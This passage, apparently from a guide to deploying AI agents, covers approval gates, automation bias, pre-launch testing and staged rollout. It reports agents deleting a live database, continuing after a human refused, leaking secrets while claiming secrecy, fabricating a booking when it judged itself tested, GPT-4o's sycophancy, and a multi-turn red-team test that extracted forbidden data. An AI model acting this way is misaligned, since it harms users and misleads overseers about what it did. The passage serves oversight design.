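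The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

Several limits were missing.

| Missing limit | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | A token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains could also delete databases |
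| Isolation | An agent at work in the test environment could reach live data |
| Separate identity | Railway's interface treated the agent's command like one from the customer's own scripts |
| A check before an irreversible action | The deletion took effect at once, with no confirmation |
| Independent backup | The recent backups seemed to vanish with the volume, and PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere |

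The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts support making the default token narrow, because a customer in a hurry will take the default.

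Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has now added the same delay to the programming interface that the agent used. This may be the best remedy because it protects against careless employees as well as agents, and it doesn't require someone to be available at all hours to approve deletions.

### When the agent should stop and ask

IMDA recommends requiring a person's approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Users may add their own requirements, such as a limit on purchases. The refund agent could stop for approval before any payment above $50, and before a smaller one if the customer has already made four claims that month.

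A request for approval should be short and describe the consequence of the action. At PocketOS, an approver would have seen a line of code that identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and nothing would have shown that it held live bookings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them. For the riskiest decisions, IMDA suggests that the approver also write down a reason.

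Tencent, the Chinese technology company, builds points into CodeBuddy, a coding agent its own engineers use, where a person must approve an action. Whether the agent needs approval by default depends on the type of action.

| Action | CodeBuddy's default |
|---|---|
| Read files | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, valid for one session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval, permanent for that project or command |
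| Fetch something from the web | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Rules to allow, ask or deny, and a trust check on each new server |

Teams can relax these defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. It requires approval again if a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks suspicious, such as a command that downloads documentation as before but now also writes an unexpected file.

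This is a sensible compromise between safety and fewer interruptions, but two of the defaults are questionable. Free access to files let the PocketOS agent find its token. Permission to run a command also lasts longer than permission to edit a file, though a command can do far more damage. One hurried approval could last for a whole project, leaving only the check for suspicious commands to stop a dangerous one. Tencent doesn't report how many dangerous commands its engineers or its software catch.

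If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent shouldn't take it. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable or when the action is a new kind that no approval policy covers. At the shop, this should mean holding a large claim until Monday and telling the customer so, because rejecting it automatically would protect the shop at the customer's expense.

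An agent must also respect a refusal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. Removing the agent's permission would have left less doubt.

Approval takes staff time. If 10% of the refund agent's 100,000 monthly requests need approval, at two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 333 hours a month, the work of two full-time people. At $30 an hour, that costs about $10,000 a month. Reviewing every request would take about 21 people.

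To cover their wages, the reviewers would have to catch at least a quarter of the costly errors made by the cheaper of the two models compared earlier. Without a payment limit, that model made 80 errors a month that cost $500 each, or $40,000 in total. All of these would be payments above $50, so they would all go to the reviewers.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

People who work with a reliable machine tend to trust it over other evidence, which is known as *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task. Those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to point out, while those without the aid missed 3% of the same events.

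Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

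In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and shifting blame to the people who operate them. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before adoption. A company has no electorate to consult, but it can test its reviewers before launch, as it does its agent.

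The largest recent body of evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and, at some point in each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

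Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action and blocks the dangerous ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The testers caught only six of those it let through, so using both would have stopped 943 and still let 110 past. A company that already has a good automatic check may gain little from adding a tired reviewer.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real developers may be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users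 choose their mode and may choose differently depending on the work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

If the shop's reviewers did no better than the testers, they would save the shop $5,440 a month and cost it $10,000. Refund clerks see different cases than the testers did and may be more alert, so the shop would have to measure its own reviewers' rate.

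Many users have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an earlier Anthropic study reposted by CFA UK, found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. The Decoder reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each step. This is a reasonable way to supervise slow, reversible work, but nobody could have stepped in during a deletion that took nine seconds.

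Users let agents act without asking largely for convenience. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval of every action contributed to 80 of the 290 damage reports, and some users had chosen it to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Asking users to write rules in advance may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, only 26 of 140 rules decided in advance whether the agent could act, and the rest required it to ask at the time. Users personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules.

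People may oversee agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. These figures suggest that people read the plans, but they don't measure how well people spot danger, since users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

### How to recognise rubber-stamping

IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the *override rate*) and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may mean that they no longer read the cases.

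A low override rate may also mean that the agent is good. If reviewers never reject a correct decision, then:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

An override rate of 1% could mean that an agent errs on 1% of cases and reviewers catch every error. It could equally mean that the agent errs on 10% of cases and reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, which would let 900 wrong decisions through in every 10,000 cases.

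Response times are also ambiguous, because some cases take only five seconds to check, but they are more informative when the shop knows what a proper check involves. If a case depends on three photographs and the reviewer approved it before they could load, the reviewer can't have checked it properly. The shop can also see whether reviewers get faster towards the end of a shift. IMDA recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from everyone else's, though a reviewer who rejects far more cases than the others may be the only one checking carefully.

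Planted errors can show whether reviewers rarely override the agent because it is good or because they aren't paying attention. The shop could add 100 wrong recommendations to the month's 10,000 cases and block any payments that would result from them. Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of them and override 1.2% of the real cases. The agent's true error rate is then about 2%, and the reviewers are approving about 80 wrong recommendations a month. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the reviewers caught only ten, the shop should stop counting their approval as a control. It could give them fewer cases, or have them decide the largest claims before they see what the agent recommends.

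## What should be shown before launch?

Before launch, a system's builders should show that it does its job at least as well as the process it would replace, that its safeguards work, and that it doesn't fail in the few ways the company can't accept. The payment limit and the reviewers reduce what the refund agent's mistakes cost, but the owner still needs to know how many mistakes to expect. With that evidence, the owner can launch the agent, launch it with conditions, delay it until a fault is fixed, or reject it.

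### Criteria set in advance

The shop should write down the results it requires before anyone runs the tests. After months of work on an agent, a team that hoped for at most 10 expensive errors will easily persuade itself that 12 is close enough. It may also report only the three measures out of twenty on which the agent did well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results, or floors, before the runs. It also keeps the measures separate, because in a combined score an agent could make up for wrong payments by being fast. The shop may change a floor later, but it should record the reason and test again on fresh cases.

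There is no official list of minimum requirements for the shop to copy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

The floors should depend on how well the present process works. Clerks make mistakes too, and a shop that demanded perfection from the agent would keep the clerks even if they made more errors. To compare the two, the shop can give both the same stored requests and ask an experienced clerk to judge the cases on which they disagree, without knowing which decisions were the agent's. The shop shouldn't treat its past decisions as the correct answers, since some of them were wrong.

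An agent can make fewer errors than clerks on average and still leave one group of customers worse off. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 2% of valid refund claims in any language, while the agent wrongly refuses 1% of those in English and 6% of those in Spanish. If 5% of claims are in Spanish, the agent's average is 1.25%, which is lower than the clerks' rate, but Spanish-speaking customers would be three times as likely as before to have a valid claim refused. The shop could launch the agent for English messages and keep sending Spanish ones to clerks until the agent improves.

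### Failures that block a launch

Some failures should stop a launch even when an agent performs well on average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures into an overall reliability score but leaves safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average. The paper treats safety as a hard constraint instead. It also suggests that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use.

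The shop might block the refund agent's launch if the agent shows a customer somebody else's order, makes a payment above $50, or keeps paying after the owner has stopped it. The list of failures that block a launch should be short, because if every awkward reply could block one, the owner would soon start granting exceptions, and an exception for a data leak would then look routine.

The other minimum results can vary with the agent's autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. The refund agent could therefore launch with a weaker result if it only drafts decisions than if it pays refunds itself, provided that clerks actually check the drafts.

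### What to test in an agent

IMDA advises companies to test whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, uses its tools properly and handles errors and unusual cases. It also recommends testing the entire workflow, not just the final answer, and testing agents both individually and together. The shop could turn this advice into the criteria below, with a row added for the safeguards.

| What to test | Example | Result needed for launch |
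|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 10,000 past requests | At most 10 expensive errors, and no more than the clerks make |
| Policy | Late returns, large claims, customers who argue | Every claim above $50 goes to a clerk |
| Tool use | Two orders whose numbers differ by one digit | The agent looks up the right order and pays once |
| Robustness | Slang, blurred photographs, a courier's tool that doesn't respond | No more wrong refusals than the clerks make, in any group of customers |
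| Other agents | A fraud agent blocks a refund that the refund agent has promised | The case goes to a clerk before the customer gets two answers |
| Safeguards and stop controls | An attempt to pay $51; the owner revokes the payment credentials | The payment service rejects every attempt, and payments stop within a minute |

The tester has to check what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 simulated tasks in customer service, sales and other business work. An agent passed a task only if it took the right actions with the right details in the right order, replied properly, left the records in the correct state and did nothing forbidden, where each of these applied. In one run, the agent passed the checks on its reply, actions and order of steps, but it had put through a $15.50 purchase twice. Only the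 check on the customer's loyalty points, which had doubled, revealed the mistake.

Across the 16 systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the task. The best system completed 83.6% of tasks and the worst 64.3%. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average of 56%, so an agent with a good overall score may still perform poorly when a company uses it for support.

Policy compliance should be measured separately from task completion, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. On the 165 tasks where Banerjee and colleagues had explicitly forbidden something, the systems avoided it in 91% of runs but passed every check in only 67%. An agent can also complete its task and still fail on safety. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and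 South Korea. In one scenario, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which were confidential. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models did the task correctly all ten times, but none of those runs met every safety criterion.

Another of their scenarios involved a refund agent. The customer had an internal risk flag, and the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not mention the flag. It then listed the flag and the internal notes in its reply to the customer. The agent reported that it had kept them secret, so a tester who relied on that report would have passed the agent.

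Tool errors are harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), agents made at least one tool error in 32% of conversations, but the number of errors correlated only weakly with overall performance. An agent can recover more easily from looking up the wrong order than from paying it, so the shop should count lookup and payment errors separately. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models they tested in simulated customer service.

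They also tested robustness by making tools fail 20% of the time and by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many did worse when the wording changed. The shop should therefore write each test request in several ways, because customers will word the same request differently.

When agents work together, a tester can take over one of them and see what the others do. If a false message from the fraud agent can make the refund agent issue a refund, an attacker needs to compromise only one of the two.

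A company should try to break the safeguards and run a drill in which it uses the stop control. At the shop's volume, the agent handles about 70 requests in half an hour. If revoking the credentials takes that long because one engineer is at lunch, the shop could lose another $3,500. The drill should also send the waiting requests to the clerks, to check whether they arrive in a usable form.

### A test of City Developments' internal agent

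City Developments, a property group in Singapore, built an agent that answers managers' questions about the company's business. A supervisor agent checks the user's role and passes the question to a second agent that handles the relevant data. The main risk was that somebody would get data they had no right to see. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested for this.

Knovel used seven user accounts with different rights across four data domains, including property and finance. For each account, it checked whether the agent answered permitted questions and refused the rest. It also ran longer conversations that moved gradually towards forbidden data. In one example, a user with access only to property data asked about a hotel's revenue. It then compared the answers with those an authorised account received, because an answer that looks vague may still contain the real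 figure.

The agent refused direct requests. It also refused an indirect request at the start of a conversation, but answered the same request after several turns of legitimate questions. Sometimes Knovel offered a partly wrong figure, and the agent corrected it. Single-message tests would have missed the problem, because it took both indirect wording and a long conversation to get an answer.

Knovel also asked for the same figures in different words. The agent gave the average time left on one property's leases as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another, which could be rounding, but it also answered "unknown" when the database held a value. After City Developments made repairs, Knovel ran the tests again. The leak was gone and the figures agreed, but the agent now refused to explain how it reached its answers. A company that retests only what it has repaired will miss such side effects.

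The work took Knovel about 240 hours, including the second round, and City Developments about 50. That much work is practical for an agent with access to a listed company's finances, but not for every tool in a register. Knovel sells such tests and reports no failure rates, so the case is better evidence that the method finds faults than that the repaired agent is safe. The agent would be safer if each database checked the user's access rights itself.

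### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the shop runs 300 tests and sees no serious failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

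| Clean runs | Failure rate they can't rule out | Failures a month, on 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 15,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 | 20 |

The true rate may be much lower, but 300 clean runs don't show that it is.

If the tests find errors, the upper limit on the error rate is higher than the observed rate. The refund agent made 8 expensive errors in 10,000 test requests, which suggests 80 a month, but the upper limit is about 144. With payments capped at $50, 144 errors would raise the monthly cost of all errors from $23,600 to about $26,800, which the owner could probably accept. The shop's criterion of at most 10 errors in the test suggests no more than 100 a month, but an agent that only just met it could make up to 170. To be 95% confident of fewer than 100, the shop would have to allow at most four errors in the test.

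Checking results by hand is a bigger obstacle to large tests than computing power. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that their best system, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost $16.12 for all 555 tasks. At that rate, 15,000 similar runs would cost about $440, plus the cost of simulating users and judging replies. A person who spent three minutes checking each result would need 750 hours.

The shop can't make up for having few cases by running each one many times, because failures tend to repeat, as Kelly and colleagues found. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows an extreme pattern on one type of task, where 11 of 13 agents never made every decision correctly in all three attempts. If failures depend entirely on the case, ten runs of each of 30 cases count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 10% rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

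Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether an agent is consistent. Banerjee and colleagues ran all their tasks three times, and the Gemini system passed 85.5% of them on average but only 78.2% all three times. It passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 30 tasks had different results in the two rounds, which the totals alone don't show.

Testing can't rule out very rare disasters. To show that the agent leaks customer data less than once a year, the shop would need about 3.6 million clean runs, three times its yearly requests. It is more practical to test the limit that restricts the agent to the current customer's orders.

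### When the tests themselves are wrong

The rule of three applies only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the agent will face. Past requests are realistic, but they don't include answers to new questions the agent might ask, so testers often have a second model play the customer. They can base its behaviour on real complaints. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) drew on about 160,000 conversations with the customer-care accounts of companies such as Delta and Walmart to build 2,500 test scenarios in 184 categories of complaint.

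Simulated customers sometimes make mistakes. In the Singaporean and Korean tests, an agent said that it couldn't find the details of a flight booking, so the simulated customer invented a confirmation number and flight times, and the agent continued with the false information. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated customer started acting as an assistant and offered to help the agent. Baek and colleagues reduced these problems by giving the simulated customers more detail about their situation.

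An agent may also behave differently because a test looks artificial. When a booking website failed to open, one agent reasoned that it was in a test environment, made up a reservation and added it to the calendar. Making the test more realistic helps, but a test connected to the live payment service could pay out real money. The shop can first test with a copy of the service that responds the same way, then make a few small real payments to its own staff.

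A test's answer key may contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in a well-known set of simulated airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Small choices by testers also affect the results. The two institutes gave the same scenarios to the same models but built their test systems separately. On Singapore's six scenarios, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs on the Singaporean system and 35% on the Korean one. A vendor can therefore report its results honestly and still give a figure very different from what the shop would measure.

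People can't realistically review 15,000 conversations, so companies often use a language model as a judge. This works fairly well when the questions are narrow and factual, such as whether an email contained a password. In the two institutes' samples, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% and 95.6% of criteria. Most disagreements were about interpretation. In one case, an agent had read only the titles of some reports that contained secrets. The judge marked the agent as having kept the secrets safe, while the human reviewer said the agent hadn't been tested because it had never seen them.

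Agreement of 99.3% is not enough to find rare errors. It means about 70 disagreements in 10,000 judgements, while the shop is looking for 8 expensive errors in 10,000 requests. The judge could miss several of them, or raise so many false alarms that they are hard to spot. For payments, the shop should use ordinary software to compare the amount paid with the order and the policy, and use the judge for things like tone. Banerjee and colleagues divide the work this way, and their judge can't overrule the software.

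People should then check everything the judge marks as a failure and a sample of what it passes. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) reported that human experts were essential at every stage of a pilot programme there, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can run many tests and still launch an update it later withdraws, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. Willison (2025) cites a user who proposed a business selling excrement on a stick. The model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. OpenAI was more worried that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

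OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

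Before launch, OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways.

| Review | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good results |
| Hands-on sessions with internal experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No reported obstacle to launch |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |

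None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems. The A/B test couldn't make up for this, because it relied on ratings and usage. That was in effect similar to the evidence OpenAI had used to train the model, and users may well give flattering answers a thumbs-up.

OpenAI then had to weigh good figures against the vague unease of a few experts, and it chose to launch, which it now describes as "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, since a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would launch very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a few days to present the model with bad plans and false beliefs and count how often it approved. This would probably have let it measure the problem the experts had sensed.

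The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

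OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Problems with deception, reliability or personality could also block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and improve its offline and A/B tests. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch matters most because, unlike a test for sycophancy, it can catch problems OpenAI hasn't yet thought to measure.

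Outside experts doubted that tests and small fixes would be enough. They considered the problem industry-wide and thought solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's own measurements since then are encouraging. In August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* reported that the score on an offline sycophancy test had fallen from 14.5 for GPT-4o to 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early measurements with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, so these results can't show how much the new launch checks contributed.

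There is better evidence that OpenAI now runs the check on small updates. Shortly after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted the announcement and complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers. One complaint doesn't refute the test, but a sycophancy score may not capture everything that users find ingratiating.

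OpenAI also began to test for related harms. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August version of the model with an update of 3 October 2025, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The addendum includes new tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which OpenAI's researchers had been studying in April but which was not yet part of the company's launch process. The company reports that the update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

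## How is a system released in stages?

A company releases a system in stages by giving it a little real work, checking the results, and giving it more only if they are good enough. It does this because a system can pass its tests and still have a serious fault. Suppose the refund agent discloses another customer's data once in 5,000 requests. A test on 10,000 past requests would miss this about 14% of the time, even if those requests were perfectly representative of future ones.

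### From shadow running to full release

In *shadow running*, the system receives real requests and makes decisions that nobody carries out. Clerks still handle refunds, and the shop compares their decisions with the agent's. Since the agent can't affect a customer, the shop can run it on every request from the first day. Engineers need to connect the agent to a copy of the payment service, or it might pay people a second time.

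Shadowing works best for a system that makes one prediction at a time. An agent that holds a conversation is harder to shadow. If the agent would have asked for a photograph and the clerk didn't, nobody learns what the customer would have sent.

A *canary release* sends a small share of real traffic to the new version. It is named after the canaries that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. Netflix engineers Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that a test environment can perhaps never fully match the live one, so some faults will always reach users. A canary release limits how many users these faults affect.

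An *A/B test* randomly assigns customers to the new version or the current process and compares the results. Without random assignment, the agent might get the easy claims and look better than the clerks. The shop should assign customers, not requests, so that someone who writes twice gets the same treatment both times. The test can compare only what the company measures, which is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test.

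Netflix also assigns users to its canaries at random, so the two methods overlap. They differ mainly in purpose, and therefore in size. A few users are enough to show that a system is badly broken, but detecting small differences takes many more. Uber, the ride-hailing company, once calculated that it needed about 18,000 users to rule out a 3% fall in a typical measure with 90% confidence. If they were split equally between the old and new versions, 9,000 would get the new one. At one request per customer, the shop would need nine months to reach 9,000 customers if it sent 1% of its traffic to the new version, and less than a month if it sent 10%.

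In *gradual expansion*, the company raises the share of requests that the system handles, perhaps from 1% to 10%, 50% and then 100%. Some problems appear only as volume grows. If a tenth of requests need a clerk's approval, the clerks get 100 a month at the first step and 10,000 at the last, when they may start approving cases without reading them carefully. Fraud may also appear late, because fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that they reach one time in a hundred.

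| Stage | What customers experience | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | No change | Wrong decisions and technical failures on real requests | How people respond to the system |
| Canary release | A few deal with the new system | Large or frequent faults in real conditions | Rare faults and small differences |
| A/B test | Chance decides who gets which version | Whether the new system does better on the chosen measures | Harms that nobody measures |
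| Gradual expansion | More people deal with it at each step | Problems of volume, such as overloaded clerks | Harms that take longer than the rollout |

### A fault that occurs once in 5,000 requests

If the shop gives the agent 1% of its traffic for a month, the agent handles 1,000 requests. The chance that it discloses somebody's data at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The faulty agent would therefore have about a four-in-five chance of disclosing no data during the month. After full release, it would disclose data about 20 times a month.

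| Share of traffic | Requests in a month | Expected disclosures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 20 | Nearly 100% |

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean requests can't even rule out a rate of 300 disclosures a month at full volume.

The small stage is still useful because it limits the damage between the first disclosure and when somebody stops the agent. If a customer takes a week to report that disclosure, an agent handling all the traffic will have made about five more by then, while one handling 1% of the traffic will probably have made no more.

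Shadow running is a better way to find this fault. If the agent drafted replies to all the shop's requests for a month, about 20 drafts would contain another customer's data, and the shop would send none of them. Ordinary software can check whether each order number in a draft belongs to the customer who sent the request. The shop would have a 95% chance of catching at least one case within 15,000 requests, which is four and a half days of traffic. But City Developments' agent gave up forbidden data only after several turns of conversation, and shadow running would probably miss such a leak.

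### How Uber releases a model

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes how the company releases models in stages. Uber has more than 400 active uses of machine learning and makes over 15 million predictions a second at peak, so even a small fault can cause widespread problems within minutes.

Uber first runs a new model on historical data from live use, a step called *backtesting*. It then runs models for most critical online uses in shadow. This covered over 75% of those uses by October 2025, and Uber planned to reach 100% by the end of that year. Models that pass receive a small share of traffic. If error rates, response times or processor load cross a threshold, the platform automatically restores the last version that worked.

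Uber also scores how ready each family of models is for safe deployment. The score combines how many models the team has evaluated offline in the past 30 days, how many deployments it has shadow-tested, how much of its code has automated tests, and how many models have active performance monitoring. By mid-2025, over 75% of critical models had reached at least the intermediate level.

The best part of this design is that the safeguards are automatic, so a team in a hurry can't forget them. The score is weaker evidence of safety because it measures whether checks exist, not whether they catch problems. Uber also gives a team full credit for shadow testing if the team runs its own experiment on business measures such as conversion, even though that can affect real customers.

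The triggers for automatic rollback suit Uber's predictive models better than an agent. A refund agent that paid a fraudster quickly and without a technical error wouldn't trigger a rollback. Uber acknowledges that agents also need behavioural measures, such as policy compliance, and says it is extending its safety practices to them. It reports that faults that once lingered for days now surface within hours, but it doesn't say how many still reach customers.

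### Staging an agent's users, tools and permissions

Besides limiting an agent's share of traffic, companies can limit who uses it and what it can do. IMDA suggests starting with trained or experienced users, approved tool connections and lower-risk internal systems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) also proposes limits on the number of tool calls, the running time and the kinds of data an agent may use. Nobody has yet tested Lonkar's framework on a real agent, but its advice to match the limits to the agent's possible actions is sensible. Limiting it to a small share of traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, while one that changes records may need shadow running or a person's approval first.

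The refund agent could begin by drafting replies for clerks, then pay claims of up to $10, and later up to $50. It could also handle staff purchases before it deals with the public. The shop should loosen one limit at a time. If losses rise after the shop raises the payment limit and admits a new group of customers in the same week, it won't know which change caused them.

Airbnb expanded access to its customer-service agent before adding to the agent's functions. It gave the agent to half of its US customers in April 2025, according to CX Dive (2025), and to all US users in English in May. Fortune (2025) reports that by October the agent could also display buttons that help people change or cancel a reservation. Half of US customers is a large first group, but an agent that mostly answers questions can do less damage than one that moves money. In August 2026, CX Dive reported that the agent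 was resolving nearly 45% of the inquiries that started with it, without help from a human agent, though that figure may include customers who gave up.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, limited users, tools and systems together. In October 2025 it released two coding agents, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, after testing them for failures and attacks. It added Claude Code in April 2026. As IMDA describes it, the first phase had three restrictions:

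- only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, because the agency could train this smaller group;
- the agents could not connect to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside tools and data;
- developers could use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access.

During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and monitoring. It also tested a procedure for connecting agents to approved MCP servers from an isolated environment. Testers attacked the new safeguards to see whether they worked.

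GovTech made three changes before the second phase. It fixed early technical problems, such as faulty settings for trusted network connections. It let users run agents in a sandbox built into the operating system, where the agents can carry out some commands without asking for permission each time. It also simplified the MCP procedure, which had required developers to maintain complicated local environments and host infrastructure themselves.

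The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to outside vendors and contractors. MCP connections are released separately and more slowly. GovTech's developers get them first, starting with the design tool Figma, and the rest of government gets them gradually, so new users don't receive the most powerful features on the day they join.

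Most of the changes made the agents easier to use, which can also help safety because people work around controls they find tedious. Asking for fewer approvals inside a sandbox is reasonable, given how rarely people refuse such requests. IMDA doesn't report how many mistakes the agents made, or what results GovTech required before it moved to the next stage. The case is a good example of how to limit an agent's first users and powers, but it doesn't show what evidence should be enough to relax those limits.

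### What each stage needs

Each stage of a release needs a condition for ending it, because without one the stage only slows the launch. The shop should write down six things before the agent handles its first live request.

| Requirement | The refund agent at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|
| Entry condition | Two weeks of shadow running on all requests, with no disclosures and no more expensive errors than the clerks make |
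| Measures | Disclosures, wrong payments, wrong refusals in each language, appeals and response time |
| Minimum duration | One month of requests, plus two weeks for appeals to arrive |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first disclosure or payment above $50, or when a sequential test shows more wrong refusals than the clerks make |
| Person who decides | The head of customer service alone can expand; the returns manager and the engineer on call can also stop |
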